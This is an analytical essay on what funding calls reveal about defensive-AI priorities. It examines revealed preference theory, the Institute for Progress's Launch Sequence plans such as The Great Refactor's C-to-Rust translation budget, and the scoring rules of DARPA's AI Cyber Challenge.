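# What Funding Calls and Public Programs Reveal About Priorities in Defensive AI

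## What grants and prizes can show about priorities

Defensive AI is the use of artificial intelligence to protect people or systems. Examples include software that finds and repairs flaws in other software, and systems that watch for disease outbreaks or help officials forecast crises. Governments, foundations and charities support this work through grants, prize contests, fellowships, and published plans for projects they hope somebody will build. The funders include DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the maker of ChatGPT.

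Most funders announce their priorities in a strategy, a press release or a request for proposals (RFP), which is a public call for project proposals within a stated scope. These are the funder's stated priorities. What the funder then pays for, maintains or cuts may suggest a different order, and an order inferred from those decisions is a revealed ranking. Revealed rankings are appealing because a funder can announce a priority without giving anything up, while money spent on one thing can't be spent on anything else. But the idea comes from an economic theory with strict conditions, which funding programs meet poorly.

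### Choices, options and prices

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. He proposed to work from consumers' choices rather than from utility, the inner value that economists assumed lay behind those choices but could not observe. Isaac's lecture notes on the subject quote Samuelson's aim of freeing the theory of consumer behavior "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept".

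Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, give the modern form of the rule. If a consumer buys a bundle of goods x at prices p when another bundle y would have cost no more, so that p·x ≥ p·y (each side is price times quantity, added up over all goods), then x is revealed preferred to y. If the consumer could not have afforded y, buying x does not show which of the two they like better. For example, a person who rents a small flat because they cannot afford a large house has not shown a distaste for large houses.

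Samuelson added a consistency test called the weak axiom. If x is revealed preferred to y on one occasion, y must not be revealed preferred to x on another. Groups often fail such tests. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household spending data frequently contradict the model in which a household chooses like one person, and that economists have turned to models in which household members bargain. A foundation with a board, program officers and outside reviewers is surely no more unified than a household.

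Economists have applied revealed preference to public bodies. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1975) worked out how to use an organization's decisions to infer a rule that it behaves as if it follows. In a second paper with the same title, McFadden (1976) applied the method to the California Division of Highways' choice of freeway routes. He tested what kind of benefit-cost calculation fitted those choices and how much weight the agency implicitly gave to indirect benefits and costs. Freeways suit the method because the agency chooses among distinct routes, so an analyst can compare the chosen route with the rejected ones.

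When researchers cannot observe the options and prices that decision-makers face, they have to supply them. In *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants* (2025), Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues asked nearly 1,000 high-ranking officials in Pakistan to pick two priorities from a list of nine, and 63.1% included education. Each official then divided a hypothetical budget between their two priorities several times, while the researchers varied the relative price of funding each. The choices were far more consistent than random ones would have been. The researchers acknowledge that the money was imaginary and that real policy is negotiated among many officials, which makes it hard to infer anyone's preferences from an outcome. They also note that the real price of pursuing a goal depends on other people's money. For example, a grant from an international organization can make education cheaper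 to pursue than health.

A funding call meets neither condition. The funder can choose only among the proposals that arrive, and outsiders usually see only the winners. A proposal's budget is the price of a team's work for a period, but nobody knows what a given amount of protection against pandemics costs compared with the same amount of protection against hackers, or even how to measure the two in common units.

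What grants can show depends partly on what funders disclose, which varies a great deal. 360Giving's *Reference*, the manual of a data standard for grantmakers, provides separate fields for the amount applied for, the amount awarded, the amount paid, and whether the grant came from an open call. Of these, the standard requires only the amount awarded. It also covers only grants that a funder made, so a funder could follow it fully and still leave the public unable to work out how many applicants it turned down. By contrast, NCI's *Number of RPG Awards*, a table from the US National Cancer Institute on its research project grants, lists 10,064 applications for new grants in fiscal year 2024 and 1,177 awards, or 11.7%. The institute awarded about 11% of the dollars that those applicants requested. The table lists renewals separately. With figures like these, an outsider can at least describe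 the choice that the funder faced.

### The classes of defensive work

Defensive AI uses AI to protect something else, such as a hospital's computers or a city's population. AI safety research aims to make the AI system itself reliable, aligned (disposed to do what its makers intend) or secure. A good way to classify a doubtful project is to ask what would be safer if it succeeded.

The two overlap when AI does the safety research. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay on which AI applications people should try to speed up, groups automated safety research with pathogen monitoring and information security. That grouping is reasonable for an essay about what to build, but using it to count funding would blur the distinction that matters most. A funding count should therefore include automated safety research with other safety research on AI.

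That leaves six classes.

- Cyber defense is AI that finds or repairs weaknesses in software and networks, or stops attacks on them. Its most ambitious product is the cyber reasoning system, software that finds and repairs vulnerabilities in code without human help.
- Biological defense includes systems that screen for attempts to synthesize dangerous viruses, and surveillance that picks up an outbreak early enough to contain it.
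- Epistemic tools help people find out what is true, forecast or reason. Forecasting systems and fact-checkers are the usual examples. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes a broader kind, meant to give people a more accurate picture of their own situation.
- Coordination tools help people negotiate, deliberate, or reach and keep agreements. Forethought warns that some of them could help a small clique gain power and hold on to it, so a funder may hesitate here for reasons unrelated to how much it values cooperation.
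- Verification is the checking of claims that the other side will not take on trust. An automated arms inspector does this for a treaty, and a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification does it for software. Forethought files treaty verification under coordination; the software half has little to do with negotiating, which is the reason for a separate class.
- Safety research on AI is the comparison class. Many funders pay for it alongside defensive uses and sometimes under the same heading.

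Some tools are still hard to classify. An AI tool that guards a company's network is cyber defense. If its builders design it to stop thieves from copying a trained model, it secures an AI system and belongs in the last class, even though the code may be almost the same.

### Money promised, granted and paid

A commitment is money promised, an award is money granted to a named recipient, and a disbursement is money paid out. Journalists often conflate the three, though the amounts can differ greatly.

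Foreign aid statistics distinguish money promised from money paid. The OECD's *ODA* (2024), a guide to official development assistance, treats commitments as a measure of what donors intend and disbursements as a measure of what they did. Donors record a commitment in full in the year they sign it, even if it covers several years, and record payments as they make them. The two figures for a single year therefore cannot be compared. An increase in commitments appears in payments only after some years, so a new program that has paid out a tenth of what it promised may be on schedule.

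Donor governments use the word "commitment" differently. OECD's *Commitments' interpretation and reporting practice of selected DAC members* (2022) gives the formal definition as a firm written obligation, backed by available funds, for a specified purpose and recipient, which is closer to an award in the sense used above. In practice, Denmark means a signed, legally binding agreement, while Canada means a project's active budget, which can go up or down. Australia mostly uses the word for its budget of payments on multi-year work, and for some countries it means a political pledge. Between 2019 and 2021, ten donor countries reported negative commitments, in some cases because they had not spent the money. Norway says anyone measuring a donor's real effort should use disbursements, because they leave nothing to interpretation.

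Norway's approach is right for measuring effort, but the award is often better evidence of priorities because it reflects a choice of one applicant over another. Later payments depend on milestones and scheduled dates.

A change in when grants are paid for can look like a change in priorities. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), funding for research project grants rose 3% in fiscal year 2025, but the number of new awards and the success rate both fell, as NIH (2026) reported. This was likely in good part because the agency paid for more multi-year grants up front. *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a notice from AONL, an association of nursing leaders, reports that 5,885 researchers won R01 grants, the agency's standard award for a research project, down from 7,720 the year before. A reader could wrongly take the higher total as a sign that medical research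 had become a slightly higher priority for the government, or the fall in winners as a sign that it had become a lower one.

### Grants, prizes, stipends and plans

Grants are the closest thing in the record to purchases because the funder judges a particular team and budget before the work begins. Each award is evidence that the project met the funder's standard at that cost.

The sponsor of a prize chooses the problem and the amount of prize money in advance, but not the winner. The choice of problem is therefore strong evidence of what the sponsor wants, while the list of winners is weak evidence, since the judges applied rules the sponsor had already written. The amount is hard to interpret because it depends on what entrants could earn from other work as well as on how much the sponsor wants a solution. Entrants may also spend more in total than the prize is worth, and until someone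 wins, the sponsor has committed the money but not paid it. A sponsor may also choose a prize because it suits the problem. For example, Forethought suggests that where good data is the bottleneck, a prize for better benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) might achieve more than collecting the data directly.

Fellowship stipends are usually about the same whatever the fellow works on, so the amount spent on each field shows little more than how many fellows work in it. Who was accepted, and with what proposal, is more informative, although fellows change their projects and good programs let them.

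Publishing a project plan takes some editing and perhaps a fee to the writer. The plan describes a stated priority in unusual detail. If a funder later pays for the project, the evidence is the payment, and it shows that funder's priorities. It therefore makes little sense to add grants, prize purses, stipends and the budgets in published plans into one dollar figure per field.

### Why a small sum need not mean a low priority

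The total a program awards in a field equals the number of applications times the success rate (the share of applications funded) times the average award. The funder has limited influence over the number of applications, largely determines the success rate, and shares control of the average award with the applicants, who write the budgets. A small total can result from few applications, a low success rate or small awards.

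Some work is cheap. A few programmers can build a forecasting tool on top of an existing model, while a network of pathogen sensors needs laboratories and staff. The model that Naseer and colleagues fitted to their officials shows how much price alone can make spending totals differ. It scores a division of resources between goals x and y as [αx^ρ + (1−α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where α is the weight on x and ρ measures how readily more of one goal makes up for less of the other. If ρ is below zero, the goals are complements, and a fall in the price of x lowers the share of the budget that goes to x. In the extreme case, a funder that cares equally about two fields insists on equal progress in both. If one field costs a quarter as much as the other, the funder will spend 20% of its money on the cheaper field and 80% on the more expensive one. Of the officials, 81.3% treated their top two priorities as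 complements. The average award distinguishes a cheap field from a neglected one, because a cheap field's small total consists of many small grants, while a neglected field would have few grants of any size.

When good applicants are scarce, a program receives few applications but has an ordinary success rate. Funders calculate that rate differently, however. NIH divides the applications it funded by those it reviewed. NSF, the US National Science Foundation, divides awards by awards plus refusals and leaves out preliminary proposals, so a program that rejects most people on a two-page outline can look generous. The number of applications also reflects more than the supply of talent, since NSF notes that it changes with the national economy and other sources of funding. If many people apply and few succeed, either the funder gives the field low priority or the proposals were poor. The success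 rate can't show which, but data on how far applications got in review can. NIH (2026) publishes a discussion rate, the percentage of applicants with at least one application that reviewers discussed. If many applicants in a field reach that stage but few are funded, the field has respectable applicants and the funder lacks the money or will to support them.

A public agency can spend only within the powers a legislature gave it, and a foundation only within its charter. If a field lies outside those limits, a lack of grants there is not evidence of low priority, because the funder could not have chosen to support it. Observers have to read the statute or charter to find these limits, since they cannot be inferred from the accounts. The accounts can show how a funder behaves within its permitted area. An agency that funds a high share of applicants in the one area the law allows, and renews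 their grants, would probably do more if it could.

Charitable funders often support work that others do not, and this may be the most misleading confounder when inferring priorities from their grants. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) describes how a grantmaker can estimate what its own money changes. The grantmaker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, first assuming that it funds the project and then assuming that it does not. The difference is the "but for" impact. In a made-up example, better patching software is worth 100 and has a 60% chance of arriving with the grant and 50% without it, because companies want it anyway, so the impact is 10. A negotiation tool is worth 40 and has chances of 50% and 5%, so the impact is 18. The grantmaker therefore funds the negotiation tool and gives nothing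 to patching software, even though it values better patching software two and a half times as much.

Forethought makes a similar argument. The market will soon produce the most obviously profitable applications anyway, so outside effort may speed them up by only weeks or months, whereas it could bring less profitable ones forward by many months or even years. Renewal decisions can help distinguish a funder that was filling such a gap from one that has lost interest. Both stop paying, but the project continues if the funder left because another backer arrived, and ends if the funder lost interest.

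Renewal also helps in interpreting a small first round. Funders start small when they want to learn whether an idea works or whether anyone will apply, and in those cases the first sum reflects their caution. Wu and Dworkin's own scheme, for example, was a pilot on a set of life-science proposals, so its scale doesn't show how much their employer, the Federation of American Scientists, valued forecasting. The second round is far more informative, especially its size relative to the first. A successful trial with no successor is one of the few clear signs of low priority that a funding record can contain, unless the funder meant it to be a single event, as many prize contests are.

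### An invented funder

This example and its figures are invented. A funder issues one call covering two fields, software patching and negotiation tools. Reviewers score every proposal on the same scale, and the funder pays $500,000 to each one that scores above a threshold, which is the same for both fields. Patching attracts 200 applications and negotiation 40, because more people know how to work on patching. In each field, one proposal in ten scores above the threshold. The later rows of the table change one thing at a time.

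| Invented case | Field | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar, same cost | Patching | 200 | 20 | 10% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| | Negotiation | 40 | 4 | 10% | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Negotiation projects cost half | Patching | 200 | 20 | 10% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| | Negotiation | 40 | 4 | 10% | $250,000 | $1 million |
| $5 million set aside for each field | Patching | 200 | 10 | 5% | $500,000 | $5 million |
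| | Negotiation | 40 | 4 | 10% | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Lower bar for negotiation | Patching | 200 | 20 | 10% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| | Negotiation | 40 | 8 | 20% | $500,000 | $4 million |

In the first case, ranking the fields by money would put patching ahead of negotiation by five to one. The funder has no preference between them, as the equal success rates suggest, and the whole gap comes from the number of applicants. When negotiation projects cost half as much, the gap doubles to ten to one, because patching has five times the applications, the same success rate and twice the average award.

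The set-aside makes even the success rate misleading. The funder has now reserved equal sums for patching and negotiation, which signals equal priority about as clearly as a budget can. Twenty patching proposals still clear the bar, but the money covers only ten, so the success rate in that field drops to 5%. In negotiation, $3 million goes unspent for lack of good proposals. Patching therefore looks favored by total spending, while negotiation looks favored by success rate. Such crowding is fairly common in practice. Good Science Project's *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* reports that when the NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, the share of applications that won funding rose only somewhat.

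In the last case the funder favors negotiation, since it accepts proposals there that it would refuse in patching. Patching still receives more money, $10 million to $4 million, but negotiation has the higher success rate, which in this case reflects the funder's preference. The negotiation figures (40 applications, 8 awards, 20%) would be the same if the funder had not lowered its standard and the negotiation teams had written better proposals. To distinguish these explanations, an outsider would need the reviewers' score for the weakest funded proposal in each field.

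## The Institute for Progress's Launch Sequence

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington, DC, that works on science, housing, immigration and AI policy. *The Launch Sequence* (2025) is its collection of plans for AI projects it wants built. IFP mostly leaves the funding to others, so the money a plan attracts is evidence of their priorities.

IFP chose projects that it believes the United States needs to prepare for advanced AI and that nobody is likely to build fast enough by default. It expects such gaps because some benefits of AI have no obvious buyer, and because some of its risks fall on the public rather than on the companies that create them. IFP may therefore have left out a field it considers important because it expects others to do the work in time.

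### The sixteen plans

IFP invited the authors rather than holding an open competition, so the first round has no success rate. Fifteen plans appeared in August 2025, and IFP (2025) announced the sixteenth, on giving AI developers access to more data, that September. IFP put nine of them under science and seven under security. The security plans are:

- *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*: generate the genetic data that AI needs to detect new outbreaks reliably.
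- *Operation Patchlight*: use advanced AI to give defenders an advantage over attackers in cybersecurity.
- *The Great Refactor*: rewrite critical open-source code automatically to remove a common class of flaws.
- *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*: protect American AI from attacks by other states.
- *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*: have the Defense Department lead exercises in attacking and defending AI models, to make the models more reliable.
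- *The Infinity Project*: use AI and mathematics to prove and improve results in science and security.
- *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*: build privacy-preserving checks into AI hardware to create trust and limit misuse.

*Operation Patchlight* and *The Great Refactor* belong under cyber defense, and the metagenomics plan belongs under biological defense. *The Infinity Project* and the hardware plan fit best under verification. The plans on Security Level 5 and sleeper agents would protect AI systems themselves, so they count as AI safety research. Five of the sixteen plans are therefore defensive uses of AI.

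The science plans include automated laboratories for discovering materials, a database of peptides for developing antibiotics, and a map of the mammalian brain that might also help make AI more robust. The nine-to-seven split is only slightly uneven, and IFP had a ready audience for science. It submitted the plans to the American Science Acceleration Project, which Senator Martin Heinrich supports and which aims to make scientific progress ten times faster by 2030. IFP also sent bound copies to all 535 offices in Congress.

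None of the sixteen plans is a tool for forecasting, public reasoning or negotiation, and none comes close to being a coordination tool. *The Replication Engine*, a plan for checking published findings automatically, comes closest to an epistemic tool, since it would help researchers learn which results hold up. But IFP presented it as infrastructure for science, and it would do little to help voters or diplomats.

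### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025) proposes using AI to translate widely used open-source libraries from C and C++ into Rust. Much of the world's software is still written in these two older languages. Their programs manage computer memory directly, so a programmer's mistake can let an attacker read private data or run malicious code. Rust's compiler checks how a program uses memory before the program runs, so translating a library could remove most flaws of this kind at once, rather than one patch at a time.

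The proposal aims to translate 100 million lines of code before 2030. Its best-known example of the problem is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. OpenSSL had five core developers at the time. The flaw affected at least half a million servers and cost an estimated $500 million or more to clean up.

Bradley and Sastry say that memory errors cause around 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, though a footnote applies the figure only to critical vulnerabilities. Either way, the figure is a share of known flaws, not of the damage from cyberattacks. They acknowledge that many attackers rely on other methods, especially tricking people, and that more would do so as memory errors became rarer. They also cite the Log4j flaw of 2021, which they note was in a Java library and was not a memory error, to show how few volunteers maintain some critical code.

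Bradley and Sastry propose that a focused research organization, a nonprofit with one technical goal and a limited life, do the work. It would first choose libraries that many programs depend on, that have little money for security, and that come with enough tests to check a translation. AI would then translate each library and improve its structure. Automated tests would compare the new version with the old one, partly by feeding both many unusual inputs, and human experts would review the result. Finally, staff would help the library's maintainers and users switch to the new version.

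Their budget comes to just under $100 million over five years.

| Item | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, including benefits and taxes | $69.9 million |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million |
| Rent, legal, travel and other overheads | $8.25 million |
| AI services | $5 million |
| Outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million |
| Total | $98.15 million |

The proposal is unclear about who should pay. Its summary calls for $100 million from the US government, but its detailed recommendations call for $50–75 million and suggest that technology companies cover 30–40% of the total. The dates are also slightly inconsistent, because an organization founded after August 2025 with a five-year budget would still be operating when the 2030 deadline passed.

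Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of about $2 billion, roughly twenty times the budget. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million on average, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. The expected damage from one vulnerability is therefore $24,000 (0.5% of $4.8 million), and adding the cost of the fix gives $27,000. At $27,000 each, saving $2 billion means removing about 74,000 memory errors. If memory errors are 70% of all vulnerabilities, the 100 million lines must contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly one per thousand lines.

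Bradley and Sastry do not state this vulnerability density, although their savings estimate depends directly on it. With one vulnerability per ten thousand lines, the savings would fall to about $200 million, still twice the budget. The real figure could also be far higher, because a single flaw in a popular library can hurt thousands of organizations. Heartbleed alone cost about a hundred times the average they use for a vulnerability. But nobody saves anything until users install the new versions, and Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that operators of critical infrastructure are often slow to update. The $2 billion estimate is best treated as a rough guess, though the project could fall well short of it and still be worth the money.

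The only funding IFP has reported for the plan is a set of grants for Bradley to explore founding a nonprofit. In January 2026, IFP wrote that the grants came from IFP itself and other philanthropic funders, but it gave no amounts. daily.dev's summary of an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* still lists securing the $100 million among the project's main challenges.

Better AI has probably not changed the project's cost much, because AI services make up only about 5% of its budget. Most of the money pays for people, and Bradley and Sastry expected human review to take more time than translation. Their budget includes 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. To cover 100 million lines in five years, each engineer would have to review more than 5,000 lines every working day. That is too fast for careful review of security-critical code, so the plan works only if automated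 checks do nearly all of the validation.

Developers made progress on translation in 2026. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) announced that the Ladybird web browser project would rewrite parts of its C++ code in Rust. He began with the JavaScript engine, which he translated using two AI coding agents. Willison (2026) noted in a post of the same title that Kling directed the work himself and chose a component with extensive tests. Bradley and Sastry set similar conditions for their first libraries, but many neglected libraries will not have such good tests or an expert as attentive.

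Checking that a translated program behaves like the original remains difficult at scale. In August 2026 Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, announced a three-year PhD project on the problem, with matching support from the British government's research funder. The announcement, *Investing in automated C to Rust translation*, says language models are convincing on small examples but weak on whole repositories, and warns that plausible code is not evidence of correct behavior. The project aims to handle repositories of hundreds of thousands of lines. The Great Refactor would have to do the equivalent hundreds of times over, and start sooner. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a translation tool, built for a DARPA research program, that likewise uses language models to translate the code but does not let them fully control the process.

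Bradley and Sastry expected general-purpose models to improve quickly and advised against spending heavily on specialized translation software in the meantime. That advice has held up well. However, they seem to have underestimated the cost of human validation, and further progress in AI would substantially reduce the total cost only if it also made validation cheaper.

### What the plans attracted

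In January 2026, IFP wrote that many of the proposals had "gained real-world traction". Its examples are funding commitments, grants, bills in Congress, and authors continuing their existing work. Four of the proposals had attracted new money or legislation.

| Plan | Heading | What it attracted | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Labs | Science | National Science Foundation program; bipartisan bill | Commitment of up to $1.5 billion |
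| Biotech's Lost Archive | Science | Philanthropic fund | Commitment, amount not given |
| The Replication Engine | Science | Bill being drafted in January 2026 | None |
| The Great Refactor | Security | Exploratory grants | Awards, amounts not given |

X-Labs is by far the largest proposal. Caleb Watney, a co-founder of IFP, proposed that the government fund 25 independent research organizations to do team-based work in AI for science. The American Institute of Physics reports that each would have received $10–50 million a year for seven years. The total would have been $1.75–8.75 billion. In December 2025, NSF asked for comments on a similar program called Tech Labs. By May 2026, it had renamed the program X-Labs and announced $1.5 billion for it over the next decade.

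IFP says that Watney's plan "inspired" NSF's X-Labs program. NSF credits think tanks, metascience experts and others for the design without naming IFP, but the program ended up with the name Watney used, and its main awards have the same range as in his plan. According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*, teams that pass a planning stage will receive $10–50 million a year for two to three years and may then be able to continue for the same length of time. IFP's claim of influence is therefore credible, although IFP described a billion-dollar program four months before NSF announced the sum.

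NSF has been slow to turn the commitment into awards. It first expected to select teams in the first half of 2026. By summer it expected the planning stage to begin in December, with up to $1.5 million for each team over nine months. In late November NSF's page for the program still listed no awards and advertised a webinar for applicants in January 2027. The $1.5 billion should not yet count as money granted or paid.

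The program is also little evidence of support for defensive AI. NSF chose five topics during 2026: scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, computation at the limits of physics, and one called "From Sequence to Function". None of these is primarily a defensive use of AI. The choice of topics is better evidence of NSF's priorities than the size of the program, because NSF could have included a security topic without asking for more money. It said it was looking for areas where American competitiveness is a priority. In September it asked the public to suggest more topics, so the list may still change.

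*Biotech's Lost Archive* is about the technical dossiers that drug companies send to the US Food and Drug Administration when they seek approval. The dossiers record how companies developed their drugs and what they discussed with the regulator, and IFP thinks they would be valuable for training AI. IFP says donors announced a fund in January 2026 to buy these documents from companies. It doesn't name the donors or the amount, so the fund could hold anything from a small trial sum to many millions of dollars. The bill based on *The Replication Engine* is even weaker evidence. Legislators draft far more bills than Congress passes, and even a law that creates a program may not fund it.

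IFP also counts authors who "are continuing to build their solutions". Sella Nevo works on Security Level 5 at RAND, a research institute, and Simon Grimm works on metagenomic sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory. Patrick Shafto works on tools for formalizing mathematics at DARPA. Andrew Payne is making brain mapping cheaper at E11 Bio, while other authors work on replication and data access. These jobs show that the plans have capable people behind them, which would matter to a donor, but not that publication brought in money. The word "continuing" suggests that much of the work was already under way.

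Three of the nine science plans attracted money or legislation, compared with one of the seven security plans. These numbers are too small to establish a preference for science. If four of the sixteen plans had been chosen at random, at most one would have been a security plan about 39% of the time. Science plans attracted far more money, but almost all of the known total is for X-Labs, a way of organizing research that could in principle support security work. The comparison may also understate support for security, since DARPA and RAND already employ people who wrote security plans and might not need a new donor.

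What these funders chose not to support is some evidence of a preference. Bradley and Sastry named NSF as a possible source of money for The Great Refactor, but NSF instead put $1.5 billion toward a general program with no security topic. The Great Refactor would have used less than 7% of that sum. But NSF's main job is to fund science, and other agencies are more responsible for cybersecurity, so this is better evidence of who took up the plans than of the government's overall priorities.

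### The 2026 call for proposals

In January 2026, IFP opened the series to anyone with an idea. The new RFP has no deadline. Applicants send a pitch of 200–400 words. IFP helps successful applicants develop their pitches into plans of up to 2,000 words, a process it expects to take 8–14 weeks. It then publishes each plan and introduces the author to funders and potential partners.

IFP pays writers $10,000 for each plan it publishes. People who suggest an idea without writing it up can receive $1,000 if IFP publishes a plan based on it, as can people who refer a successful author. The $10,000 fee is the same for every field and very small compared with the cost of a project. The Great Refactor's budget would cover the fees for nearly 10,000 plans.

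The 2025 plans were mainly for the US government. In 2026 IFP widened its scope to include projects that philanthropy alone could fund, and promised to spend more effort on checking and refining them. It attributed the change to large new sources of funding, including the OpenAI Foundation's commitment and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's shift toward AI for curing disease. It said donors and officials were asking where the money should go. Its advisers include the head of ARIA, a British government research funder, so some of the people commenting on plans also help decide what to fund elsewhere.

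IFP also added a third area, "adapting institutions", which covers both classes missing in 2025. Under epistemic integrity, it suggests tools to trace where information came from and credentials that let people prove they are human online without revealing who they are. It also suggests extending Community Notes, which lets users add context to social media posts, to the rest of the internet. IFP favors such distributed systems because it does not want any one company or group to decide what is true.

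IFP's ideas for coordination are more ambitious. It wants AI agents that can represent a person's goals to other agents, and platforms where these agents can negotiate while keeping sensitive information private. It also suggests neutral AI mediators that could settle disputes quickly. It argues that many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because finding the other parties, negotiating terms and enforcing them costs too much.

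The call lists three examples under epistemic integrity, two under coordination, and twelve under the four main security headings. Some ideas listed elsewhere are also epistemic tools, such as software that simulates a policy's effects before a government adopts it. These fields have clearly risen among IFP's stated priorities. None of its 2025 plans covered them, and they now make up a substantial part of the call. IFP also invites pitches on subjects it did not list, and the examples are not quotas.

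By September 2026 the collection had gained one plan, in science. IFP (2026) announced *The Deliverome Project* in May, together with a new nonprofit called Deliverome Bio. The nonprofit will map proteins on the surface of human cells so that researchers can send medicines to the right ones, and hopes to increase the number of usable targets tenfold within five years. Pferdehirt (2026), in *Radial Supports The Deliverome Project*, announced $5 million in seed funding from Radial, the life sciences division of the research funder Astera Institute. Anthropic and two companies that make tools for studying proteins also supported the launch. The new model worked much as IFP intended, with the plan, founding team and philanthropic award all appearing in the same week.

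In November, IFP published a piece on classifying brain cells that closely resembles one of the science ideas in the call, although it is unclear from IFP's publications list whether the piece belongs to the series. The list also includes a June guide to securing the synthetic DNA supply, written partly for founders and funders. IFP therefore kept working on security outside *The Launch Sequence*, so the lack of new security plans in the series is not a sign that it lost interest.

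No plan from the third area had appeared by September, eight months after the call opened, although IFP's timetable allowed enough time for several. Neither the call nor the May announcement gives the number of pitches, so outsiders can't tell whether IFP received few good ideas on institutions, rejected the ones it got, or was still developing them.

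## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a prize contest that DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 to see whether AI could find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, which had to search and patch altered copies of real open-source programs. Unlike IFP, which had to look for funders for its plans, DARPA had its own money, and it spent all of this program's budget on cyber defense. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, became a partner in 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed technical advice and credits for AI models or computing.

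*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the contest, compares it with the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2014 to 2016. Systems in the earlier contest attacked and defended custom-made programs in machine code, while those in the new one worked on the source code of real C and Java projects and could use large language models. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organizers, helped write the study. These ties gave the researchers access to the full competition database, but also some interest in how the contest looks.

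### Entry and the semifinal

At the launch in August 2023, DARPA (2023) offered a funded track for small businesses and an open track. It soon turned the funded track into another prize, offering up to seven small businesses $1 million each for a written concept (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes*, 2023). Open-track teams submitted a five-page technical plan and competed only for the later prizes.

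In March 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven small-business winners. Government judges had scored each concept on its feasibility, technical approach, open-source strategy and overall quality. This was the part of the contest most like a grant program, because DARPA paid for promising proposals rather than results. DARPA called the response "robust" but didn't say how many submissions it received, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

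DARPA (2024) held the semifinal that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Nearly 40 systems worked on versions of five programs, including the Linux kernel and the SQLite database, in which the organizers had planted 59 flaws. Systems earned points for finding and repairing flaws, adjusted for accuracy and the range of flaw types they could handle. Together they found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real bug in SQLite. The top seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final.

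Zhang and colleagues count 42 competing teams, so one in six advanced. DARPA had capped places at seven in advance, so this rate mostly reflects how many teams entered.

Four of the seven teams that won small-business awards reached the final, compared with three of the other 35 or so teams. The judges may have picked strong teams, or the extra $1 million may have paid for better engineering. Team Atlanta, which won the final, had no small-business award.

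### What a system had to do in the final

The final began with three unscored practice rounds in 2025. In the scored round, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, and their builders could not intervene. The organizers used GitHub, a code-sharing site, to imitate ordinary software development. Each system had 12 hours to search the whole codebase after a simulated release of a new version, and six hours to check a simulated proposal to change the code.

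A system could submit four things:

- A proof of vulnerability is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, which shows that the flaw is real.
- A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw and leaves the program working.
- A SARIF assessment is a verdict on whether a warning from another security tool is correct. SARIF is a standard format for such warnings.
- A bundle links the proof, patch and warning that concern the same flaw, so that a developer receives one report.

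All seven teams looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Most teams improved their fuzzers by having a language model read the code and write scripts that produced better starting inputs. Five teams also had models pick out suspicious code and write an input to exploit it directly. The two methods complemented each other, because the fuzzer could still use a model's failed input as a good starting point.

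To write a patch, a system usually prompted a model for a fix, rebuilt the program, and reran the crashing input and the project's own tests. If the patch failed, the system sent the error messages back to the model for another attempt. Team Atlanta ran eight patching agents with different designs, expecting each to succeed where others failed. The team called All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain kept its design simple and tried 23 strategies. It used AI to write more than 90% of its code.

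### How the rules ranked repair above discovery

Proving a flaw was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a SARIF assessment up to 1. Each value fell linearly over the time allowed, reaching half at the deadline. DARPA (2025) summarized the priority as giving patching three times as much weight as finding a flaw.

Bundles widened the gap in practice, because correctly linking a proof to a patch earned half their combined value, or up to 4 more points. Correct links to a SARIF warning added up to 3 points.

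| Work on one flaw, submitted at once | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof only | 2 |
| Proof and patch, without a bundle | 8 |
| Proof and patch, correctly linked | 12 |
| Proof, patch and SARIF assessment, all correctly linked | 16 |

A system that found a flaw but didn't patch it earned a sixth of what it could have earned by also patching the flaw and linking the patch to the finding, even without a SARIF warning.

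In the semifinal, a team could submit patches only for flaws it had found itself, which hurt teams that were good at patching but bad at finding flaws. The organizers dropped that condition for the final. They also tested each patch against every crashing input that any team had submitted for the flaw, so a patch that blocked only one way of triggering the flaw would fail.

The penalty for mistakes was fairly mild. The organizers multiplied a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate, so a team lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy and about 6% at 50%. Bundles were riskier, because one wrong link turned the whole bundle's reward into a penalty. Zhang and colleagues say the organizers wanted to discourage reports that would waste developers' time while leaving room for experiments.

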